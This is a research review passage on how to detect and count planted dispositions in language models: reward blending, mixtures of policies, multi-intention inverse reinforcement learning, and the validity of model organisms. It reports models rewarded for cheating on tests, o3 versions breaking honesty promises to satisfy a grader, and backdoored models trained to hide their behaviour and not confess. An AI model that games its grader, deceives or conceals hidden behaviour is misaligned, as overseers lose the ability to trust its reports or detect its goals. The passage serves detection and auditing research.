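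## Models trained on blended or alternating rewards

Experimenters usually plant backdoors and personas by fine-tuning a model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often use several reward functions at once, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety, but training on two rewards does not always produce two subagents.

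### The best policy for a blended reward

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, write the objective as

$$J(\pi) = E[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here *π* is the policy, meaning the probability of each answer *y* to a prompt *x*, and *π*₀ is the policy of the starting model. The KL divergence measures how much the two policies differ, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*r*/*β*) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. For a blend of two rewards, this gives

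$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{w_1 r_1(x,y) + w_2 r_2(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

This is a logit in which each answer has a single utility, equal to the log of its starting probability plus its blended reward divided by *β*. The correct number of classes is therefore one, however many rewards were blended. If the starting model already had several classes, though, they could survive the training.

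If the weights add up to one, the same policy is also a product of the best policies for the separate rewards, each raised to the power of its weight. This is the logarithmic pooling of Lee and colleagues, which mixture methods cannot separate into its component policies.

In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) derive a similar product and treat the single class as a defect. They argue that merging rewards before training produces a "compromise policy" that serves every reward poorly. Their method trains one policy per reward in a shared network, with a short learned prefix to select each policy. To generate each token, the model adds these policies' scores for every possible token and subtracts the scores from a policy trained to fail. The combined policy still has one set of preferences, but an experimenter who instead used one randomly chosen prefix per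 conversation would have a model with known classes.

### Alternating rewards, with and without a cue

Under an alternating reward, only one reward function scores each episode. Suppose a coin flip decides which one, and nothing in the prompt shows the result. An answer then earns (*r*₁ + *r*₂)/2 on average and the penalty is unchanged, so the objective is the same as for an equal blend. If a cue in the prompt shows which reward applies, the best policy uses exp(*r*₁/*β*) in some contexts and exp(*r*₂/*β*) in the others. Data from many contexts then come from a mixture of two policies, in proportion to how often each cue appears.

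For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, which the starting model gives equally often. Answer A scores 1 on the first reward and 0 on the second, and answer B scores the reverse. The third answer, a compromise, scores 0.8 on both. With *β* at 0.1, the best policies are as follows.

| Training | Answer A | Answer B | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward only | 88% | under 0.1% | 12% |
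| Second reward only | under 0.1% | 88% | 12% |
| Alternating, with a cue (average) | 44% | 44% | 12% |
| Blended, or alternating without a cue | 4.5% | 4.5% | 91% |

The two classes would again not show up in a simple tally, but they do show up in repeated answers. In the model with a cue, two answers match 79% of the time when they come from the same context and 40% when they come from different contexts. In the blended model, both figures are 83%.

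The contrast depends on how strongly training changes the model. If *β* is 1 instead of 0.1, the blended model picks the compromise 40% of the time and the model with a cue picks it 37% of the time. In the model with a cue, two answers then match 38% of the time if they come from the same context and 34% of the time if they come from different contexts. There are still two classes, but an analyst would need far more data to find them.

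A blended reward does not always produce moderate behaviour. If the compromise scores only 0.4 on each reward and *β* is 0.1, the blended model picks A and B each 42% of the time. It appears to switch between two extremes, although every choice is an independent draw from one policy.

Cues can also be unreliable. If the context shows only that the first reward applies with probability *p*, the best policy is the one for a blend with weights *p* and 1 − *p*. When *p* is 0.8, the model in the original example picks the compromise as often as answer A. If *p* varies smoothly from one context to the next, so do the preference weights, and training on the alternating reward has planted continuous heterogeneity. Separate classes should appear only when the cue is clear.

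### Predicting a blended policy from its parts

These formulas describe the best possible policy, which real training may not reach. Hamidieh and colleagues tested how closely models follow the product formula after training. They trained copies of Qwen3-0.6B, which they call experts, on 20 simple rewards for features of text such as readability and vocabulary diversity. They trained other copies on blends of 2 to 16 of these rewards and compared each one with a weighted product of the experts. They repeated the test with rewards from larger models that judge answer quality.

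The paper's method, PoEM, estimates the weights of the product without using the model trained on the blend. It uses the blended reward to score sample answers to a few hundred prompts, then finds the weights that best predict those scores from the experts' log-ratios, log *π*ₖ − log *π*₀, which measure how much each expert's training raised or lowered the probability of an answer. An analyst who had the blended model but not its reward could try the same regression with that model's log-ratio as the target.

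The table gives medians over the blends. The reward error is 0 if the product gains as much reward as the trained model and 1 if it is as far off as the starting model. The relative divergence, calculated with the true weights, is below 1 if the product behaves more like the trained model than the starting model does.

| Experts | Blends | Reward error, fitted weights | Reward error, true weights | Relative divergence |
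|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text features, trained with GRPO | 32 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Text features, trained with DPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 1.05 |
| Four reward models, trained with PPO | 8 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, trained with PPO | 3 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

GRPO and PPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that train a model on scores for its own new answers, while DPO uses a fixed set of ranked answers. Repeating the training with a different random seed gave errors of 0.12 for GRPO and 0.17 for DPO, so some of the error is ordinary variation between training runs. For the text features, the researchers had to strengthen the product because GRPO and DPO discard the scale of the reward.

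The fitted weights predicted the reward about as well as the true weights did, except with GRPO. This is only indirect evidence that PoEM recovered the weights. Weights fitted on about 100 prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.94 (GRPO) and 0.97 (DPO) with weights fitted on all 323, but this measures how stable the estimates are, not whether they are correct.

The DPO result also shows that a model can match another's reward without matching its preferences. The product earned nearly as much reward as the trained models, but it behaved more like them than the starting model did in only 13 of 32 cases. With GRPO and PPO, it did so in all 43 cases. Those results fit the view that a blended reward plants one class. They would be stronger evidence for it if the comparison had included a mixture in which a single expert writes each answer.

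A model trained on a blend of rewards can also be a compromise between two experts. Hamidieh and colleagues trained models on blends of two rewards, one for correct answers to mathematics problems and one for short answers. The product of the two experts came within 1.3 percentage points of the trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length, while the better of the two experts was off by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

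Different rewards can plant similar preferences. The log-ratios of the 20 experts trained with GRPO varied along only about half as many effective directions as their rewards did. In another group of ten experts, trained on reward models from different organisations, nine experts' log-ratios explained a median of 88% of the variation in the tenth's, compared with 50% for the rewards themselves. Experimenters who plant two classes with two rewards should therefore check that the resulting policies differ. If the policies barely differ, it is not a serious mistake for a method to merge them.

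### Mixtures of conditional policies

An experimenter can also plant a mixture directly and then study how reinforcement learning affects it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They put the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" before easy multiple-choice science questions and wrote answers for two characters, Alice and Bob (unrelated to the quirky models of the same names). Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. Each answer starts with the character's name.

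The researchers fine-tuned the model on 1,500 of these answers, split equally between the characters. Afterwards it answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half, regardless of the label in the prompt. In a backdoored model the prompt determines which disposition is active, whereas here the character is determined only as the model starts to write.

Experimenters who sample each answer from a fresh copy of the conversation would therefore have to copy it from a point after the name appears. If the character then persists, asking one question under each label should produce exactly one refusal every time. A single chooser that refuses at random half the time would produce exactly one refusal in only half the contexts.

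Barzdukas and colleagues next applied reinforcement learning to questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. On the same questions, its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B. Training only on label B had the reverse effect. The formula for the best policy does not predict the drop to zero, because training never scored answers under the other label. The drop happened because the model had learned Alice's answers and refusals together, so rewarding the answers also made the refusals more likely.

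To explain this, the researchers analysed an idealised mixture in which the characters stay fixed and training changes only their weights. Each weight *w* depends on a score *η* through a softmax, so a higher score means a larger weight, and training changes the score at the rate

$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar{R})$$

where *r* is the average reward of character *i* and *R̄* is the average over the whole mixture. Suppose Alice earns 0.6 under label A, Bob earns nothing, and their weights are equal. The average is 0.3, so Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that every character with less than the highest reward eventually disappears. If several characters tie for the highest reward, those that started with more weight pull further ahead of the others.

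An experiment with dates is consistent with this last result. The researchers planted three policies, which answered questions dated up to 2024, 2025 and 2026 respectively and refused later ones. The policies' shares of the fine-tuning data were 80%, 15% and 5%. The researchers then trained the model on questions dated 2025, which the last two policies answer equally well. The 2025 policy ended with 81% of the weight, so its lead over the 2026 policy grew from about 3:1 to at least 4:1. After further training on 2026 questions, the 2026 policy had 96%. An experimenter who plants two dispositions in known shares and then trains the model further must measure the shares again.

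The construction also worked with twenty policies, each of which answered under three of six labels. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under all three, and accuracy under the other labels fell to zero.

The most informative variation replaced the names with languages. One policy reasoned in English, answering under label A and refusing under label B, while the other reasoned in Chinese and did the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered correctly 90% of the time when it reasoned in English under label A, and 88% of the time when it reasoned in Chinese under label B. If the model is a mixture of two fixed policies, these rates and the share of Chinese reasoning should predict its overall accuracy before and after reinforcement learning on label B.

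| Stage | Label | Reasoning in Chinese | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | A | 40% | 54% | 55% |
| After fine-tuning | B | 42% | 37% | 38% |
| After reinforcement learning | A | 95% | 5% | 11% |
| After reinforcement learning | B | 97% | 85% | 87% |

The predictions are close, and the largest error is about the same size as the variation between training runs (6 points). So reinforcement learning seems to have changed the weights much more than it changed the policies. This version was harder to build, and the researchers had to revise the reasoning examples before fine-tuning produced a stable mixture.

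The description was also less exact when the unhelpful character gave the letter after the correct one instead of refusing. Accuracy under the untrained label then fell to 15% rather than zero. A model that often gets the question wrong will sometimes pick the right letter by chance. When the researchers replaced the labels with two sets of questions, training on one set still reduced accuracy on the other to zero.

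Barzdukas and colleagues read the weights from the names or the language, so they did not need a latent class analysis. Their models would suit a recovery test well. An experimenter could give an analyst only the answers, with the names removed, and then check the analyst's classification against the names.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with several intentions

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a multi-step agent's reward function from whole sequences of its actions. Multi-intention versions assume that different rewards produced different parts of the data. Recovering even one reward is difficult, because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

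Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, allow the active reward to change from one step to the next. Latent class analysis assumes that the disposition stays fixed within a context, so their method, PRISM, could help where that assumption fails. It fits the rewards by expectation-maximisation. A small recurrent network reads the sequence so far and gives each intention *k* a prior probability *f*. The method then updates this with the action *a* that the agent took in state *s*:

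$$P(z_i = k) = \frac{f_k(i)\, \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_j(i)\, \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Suppose the network gives a 70% chance that an agent is heading for its goal and a 30% chance that it has given up. The agent then steps away from the goal, which has probability 0.1 if it is heading there and 0.8 if it has given up. The chance that it has given up rises to 0.24/(0.07 + 0.24), or 77%. In the other half of each round, the method trains the network to predict these probabilities and re-estimates each reward, weighting each step by the probability that the reward was active.

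Sheng and colleagues tested recovery on a simulated agent in a grid of 25 squares. The agent heads for one corner, but each time it meets a barrier it becomes more likely to give up and return to the opposite corner. They generated 1,024 sequences and set the method's number of intentions to two. The table gives the average error in the recovered values of the squares, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Heading for the goal | Giving up |
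|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two rewards | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Earlier two-reward method (HIQL) | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Single reward (IAVI) | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The paper states that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions, but in its own figures the single-reward method had a lower error for the goal intention. The second reward reduced the error for the giving-up intention by only 17%. PRISM predicted held-out actions best, and its estimate of the active intention followed the agent's growing frustration in an example sequence. PRISM seems to have been better at detecting the switch than at recovering what the agent wanted afterwards.

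Researchers using the method must choose the number of rewards themselves. On recordings of mice in a maze, the average held-out log-likelihood was −0.87 with one reward, −0.76 with two, −0.65 with three, −0.59 with four and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the gains were smaller after that and because the three rewards could be interpreted as intentions to look for water, go home and explore. For a robot arm, the score improved up to six rewards, but they presented four because the extra ones covered segments too short to interpret.

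Held-out likelihood may be an especially poor guide here. In the mouse experiment, the network's input at each step includes the action that the rewards are supposed to explain. If the held-out score uses the same input, the network can select an intention that fits the action already in its input, and adding intentions gives it more options.

In *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) group sequences of behaviour before they estimate any rewards. Their method trains a network to place similar sequences close together, links each sequence to its nearest neighbours, and looks for groups in the resulting graph. It then learns one reward for each group. The method determines the number of groups from the data by selecting a grouping that stays stable when the graph's settings change.

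The researchers trained three or six expert policies for each of five simulated robots and collected 100 sequences from each policy. For comparison, they ran Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the groups and rewards together and needs the number of groups in advance. The table gives the adjusted Rand index.

| Robot | Planted policies | Behaviour-first | Ess-InfoGAIL, correct number | Ess-InfoGAIL, told 12 |
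|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

For Reacher, a robot arm that moves its fingertip to a target, the behaviour-first method found twelve groups instead of six. It split each planted policy's sequences by which way the elbow was bent. Splitting six groups of 100 into twelve groups of 50, with no other errors, would give an index of 0.62, so the elbow split accounts for nearly all of the lost score.

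Mone and colleagues regard the extra groups as a discovery, and the groups do reflect real differences in behaviour. But the reward that trained each policy depends only on where the fingertip is, so the two groups have the same goal and reach it in different ways. Counting them separately would be a mistake in a search for subagents. A language model could produce a similar split if it pursued one preference with two styles of reasoning or two ways of using a tool.

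The split also affected the learned rewards. The researchers measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means equivalent. For Reacher, the best version of their method averaged 0.71 for single groups, worse than the 0.62 of Ess-InfoGAIL with the correct number of groups. Combining the rewards of the two elbow groups reduced the distance to 0.54.

The method grouped every Hopper sequence correctly but still learned inaccurate rewards, which were 0.56 from the true ones.

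### Preferences for the grader or the developer

A model whose goal is to satisfy its developer and one whose goal is a high score behave identically when the grader, the process that scores their answers, rewards what the developer wants, so their behaviour in those cases can't distinguish them. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore put the two goals in conflict by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. One set describes a grader that rewards finishing the task and developer leadership that prefers honesty, and the other describes the reverse. They measure reward-seeking by the difference in the copies' behaviour.

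Højmark and colleagues validated the measure on model organisms with known optimisation targets. They also applied it to a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests to raise its reward. Such training should make a model more likely to act on its grader's preferences, and this version shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

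They then used it on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%.

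This comparison shows which authority a model favours on average, but cannot show how many classes there are. A single chooser that gives the grader's preference a large weight could produce both figures for the late version. So could a mixture in which the model follows the grader in 78% of contexts, always breaks its promise in 9% and always keeps it in 13%. The mixture is realistic because, as Højmark and colleagues note, a model may think about graders in some kinds of task and not in others.

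Including several promises in the same context would help tell these explanations apart. Suppose the late version has learned that the grader rewards finishing, and each context contains four promises. Under the mixture explanation, the model would keep all four in 13% of contexts, whereas a single chooser that decides on each promise independently would do so in only 0.03%.

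## Whether planted models resemble models with dispositions of their own

The main objection to every recovery test is that a method that finds planted subagents could still miss any that ordinary language models contain. Those would have formed during training on far more varied data than experimenters use to plant a disposition. Planting might make a disposition unusually easy to detect, or it might damage the model, so that the method responds to the damage instead.

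### Traces of the planting

Anthropic raised this objection to its own sleeper-agent probes. Its comparison with a clean model doesn't answer the objection, because the clean model lacked both the hidden behaviour and the fine-tuning that created it, so either difference could have caused the wide separation.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that fine-tuning on one subject leaves marks that show up even when the model is reading about something else. They ran each fine-tuned model and the model it came from on the same 10,000 passages of general text. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the result over all the passages:

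$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x_n)\right]$$

Here *h* stands for the activations at token position *j* of passage *x*. The researchers then translated each average difference into the words it made the model most likely to produce. For a model trained on false facts about baking, those words included "culinary". Adding the difference to a model's activations while it wrote also made its text resemble the fine-tuning data.

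An AI agent that had these results and could send five prompts to the two models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 model organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results. Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. Every training example concerned the same subject, so the model could improve its predictions by always favouring that subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

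These traces would not directly help a latent class analysis, which looks for differences between contexts, because an average difference is the same in every context. They would help methods that compare a suspect model with a clean one, unless those methods first remove the average difference. Narrow training might still make the contexts easier to separate by exaggerating the effect of a trigger, but the study did not measure this.

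*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test of transfer. The researchers took three activation-reading tools that had helped investigators find planted behaviour and tried them on behaviour nobody had planted. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". Another language model read the original conversation and predicted whether edits like this would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions.

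The task changed along with the behaviour, which weakens this evidence against transfer. Earlier tests involved identifying a model's hidden behaviour, whereas this one involved finding the cause of a visible behaviour. The tools' output often mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. The tools might have done just as badly at predicting how edits would affect a planted model.

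### Damage to the model

Narrow training can also harm a model in ways unrelated to the planted disposition. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose three criteria for a valid organism:

- It shows the planted behaviour when the trigger is present and not otherwise.
- It keeps the original model's general knowledge and ability to chat.
- Its written reasoning and its activations remain hard to tell from the original model's.

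All eleven earlier studies in the review measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but none fully reported whether the model could still hold an ordinary conversation.

Wang and colleagues applied these criteria to two published suites of organisms. The models in one suite, Pando, follow a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. In a sample of 80, the models kept 86% of the original model's chat quality but scored only 47% on the naturalness of their reasoning, where 100% means that a judge cannot tell it from the original's. Retraining them on the same rules with DPO reversed much of this loss. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, improved most at revealing the rule where general knowledge and chat quality recovered most. In the other suite, the Model Organism Lottery, the logit lens worked better on organisms with more general knowledge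 (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 models).

In these two suites, damage made planted behaviour harder to find, whereas the traces that Minder and colleagues found make it easier. The pattern was less consistent in a third set of organisms, which Wang and colleagues trained to give biased medical answers. A similar tool recovered more of a racial bias from models with better medical knowledge, but less of a gender bias from models with better chat quality. The quality of an organism therefore seems to affect what a tool can recover, but not always in the same direction. Wang and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational.

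Damage to a model's preferences matters most for methods that work from its choices. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier report of such damage, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, which scores models from 0 to 1 on how coherent their preferences are. Almost every organism tested scored well below the model it came from. Many of these organisms did nearly as well as before on a test of general knowledge, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem. In the comments on the report, one critic accepted that the loss of coherence might be real but called the other evidence of damage weak.

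Inconsistent choices can also reflect indifference. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tried to rule this out with 175 short questions that were high-stakes or had a clearly desirable answer. They asked each question 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Sixteen ordinary models averaged 1.06 effective positions per question, calculated with the same formula as the effective component count. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code averaged about 2.4. When asked who it was, it gave five incompatible identities, while the original GPT-4.1 always took the same position. The fine-tuned model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a mathematics test, so some of its contradictions may reflect lost ability.

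The supposed ground truth is also doubtful for some of these organisms. One learned harmless facts that together match Adolf Hitler's biography, and other researchers had reported that it takes on Hitler's persona. Graham and colleagues found that it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. A version with a trigger made the same mistake when the trigger was present. An experimenter who assumed this model had a planted persona with its own preferences could be wrong about what a method ought to find.

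### How damage could produce a spurious class

Nobody appears to have fitted a latent class model to a planted model damaged by fine-tuning, so what follows is an inference. Suppose a model without subagents picks the safer of two options 90% of the time, and each context contains ten such choices. Fine-tuning then makes 15% of its answers random. If the damage affects each answer independently, the model still behaves like a single chooser, only slightly noisier, and picks the safer option 84% of the time. It picks the riskier option at least five times out of ten in only 1.3% of contexts.

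If the damage instead affects whole contexts, so that 15% of them contain only random answers, the figure rises to 9.5%. With enough contexts, a latent class analysis would report a second class. This class would be scored as spurious because nobody planted it, although the method would have detected a real effect of the training. An analyst could recognise the class by its answer probabilities, which would all be close to 50%. An identity that the model adopts at random and keeps for the rest of the conversation would be harder to dismiss, because its answers could be consistent.

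Graham and colleagues, like Costa and Vicente, sampled every answer separately, so their results don't show whether contradictory identities persist. The results do show that clustering text can exaggerate the number of positions. An automatic method that grouped answers with similar meanings found an average of 6.3 clusters per question, while the judge found 1.5.

### The case for planted models

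The main argument for planted models is still that only they come with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues could check the effect of each prompt edit, but they did not treat their explanations of the behaviour as ground truth.

The contrast with ordinary training can also be overstated. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) point out that some companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, so some systems in real use are made much as model organisms are. They add that the later stages of a leading model's training are probably much narrower than its pretraining. They still advise caution in extrapolating from narrow fine-tuning to other settings.

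Failure on planted models can also be informative, because if planting makes dispositions easier to see, a method that misses them there will probably miss subtler ones elsewhere. This argument works only if the model is undamaged, since damage can hide a disposition that the method would otherwise have found. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case model organisms, which show how hard a problem could get and need not be realistic, from constructed ones, which should resemble the real case but need not be hard. A backdoored model with a common trigger is neither hard nor especially realistic, so it is suitable only for a first check.

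### Making planted behaviour harder to find

Experimenters can also make the test harder. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in some models with conversations that demonstrated it and in others with documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate evasive answers or by also using confessions as examples to avoid.

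An AI investigator questioned each model using various tools and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models trained only on documents and evasive answers, and 22.2% for models trained on demonstrations and on confessions to avoid. In the easier group, the best tool, which had the model continue many varied pieces of text, reached 86.6%. In the harder group, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the twelve did worse. Testing only the easier models would have made the tools seem far more effective than they are.

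Some of the variation could arise because certain training methods plant a behaviour more strongly than others. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this in 61 small models with harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often with every method. The success of interpretability tools still varied widely. The quirks were often hardest to find when the researchers built them into the model's original preference training instead of adding them afterwards.

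Distillation, here training a clean model of a different design on an organism's answers, made the quirks even harder to find. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in the original organisms and 16.3% of the time in the distilled ones.

Neither study tested whether a tool could count dispositions, so it is unclear how much the training method would affect a latent class analysis. Some AuditBench models would suit such a test. One gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else, so its evaluations of users' work should form two classes if enough contexts involve those researchers.

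### Controls

The best control for damage is a sham fine-tune, modeled on sham surgery. Experimenters would train a second copy of the model on neutral data that match the planting data in amount, length, format and trigger words. For the quirky models, Alice and Bob would appear equally often, and both would answer correctly. If a method finds an extra class in the sham model as often as in the planted one, the class is probably a side effect of fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente's comparison with secure code was a control of this kind. A sham fine-tune cannot show whether a natural disposition would be as easy to detect as a planted one.

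Using several planting methods addresses visibility more directly. If a statistical method finds the same two classes whether the experimenters used demonstrations, documents, reinforcement learning or distillation, its success probably doesn't depend on the traces of one kind of training. Trying several planting methods may also be more useful than repeating one. When Szablewski and colleagues shuffled the order of the training data for one quirk, the results changed much less than they did between training methods.

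Mixing unrelated data into training is a less reliable control. Minder and colleagues found that adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts made the traces much weaker, although one model then learned the planted facts less well. Graham and colleagues restored coherence to normal in two politically slanted organisms by mixing in innocuous data, but ran only a few trials. When Szablewski and colleagues used equal amounts of quirk-related and unrelated data, activation oracles did worse in two of eight comparisons, better in two and about the same in four. In all six of Wang and colleagues' comparisons, adding chat data made the model's reasoning less like the original's, partly because the model picked up the style of the added data.

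Wang and colleagues instead recommend moving the fine-tuned weights partway back towards the original weights. In one organism, keeping 80% of the change left the planted behaviour about as frequent as before and brought the model closer to the original on the other criteria. Experimenters can check directly whether the model's preferences survived. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses Arcadia Alignment's coherence score for this check on models trained to underperform deliberately, and reports a favourable trade-off between coherence and the strength of the planted behaviour.

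Blind analysis guards against bias from the analyst's expectations. Someone who knows that a model has two personas may keep adjusting the features and settings until two classes appear. In a blind test, the analyst would receive planted, sham and untouched models under code names and record an estimate of the number of classes in each before learning the answers. The investigators in AuditBench and the Model Organism Lottery did not know the planted behaviours, though they did not have to count classes.

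A model that leaks its training data can undo the blinding. Arcadia Alignment collected 18,584 pieces of text from smaller AuditBench models trained on documents, and 15.2% mentioned the fictional AI system or laboratory that those documents describe. Some of these passages also described the hidden behaviour. Experimenters can keep this information from the analyst by providing only the coded choices, not the text.
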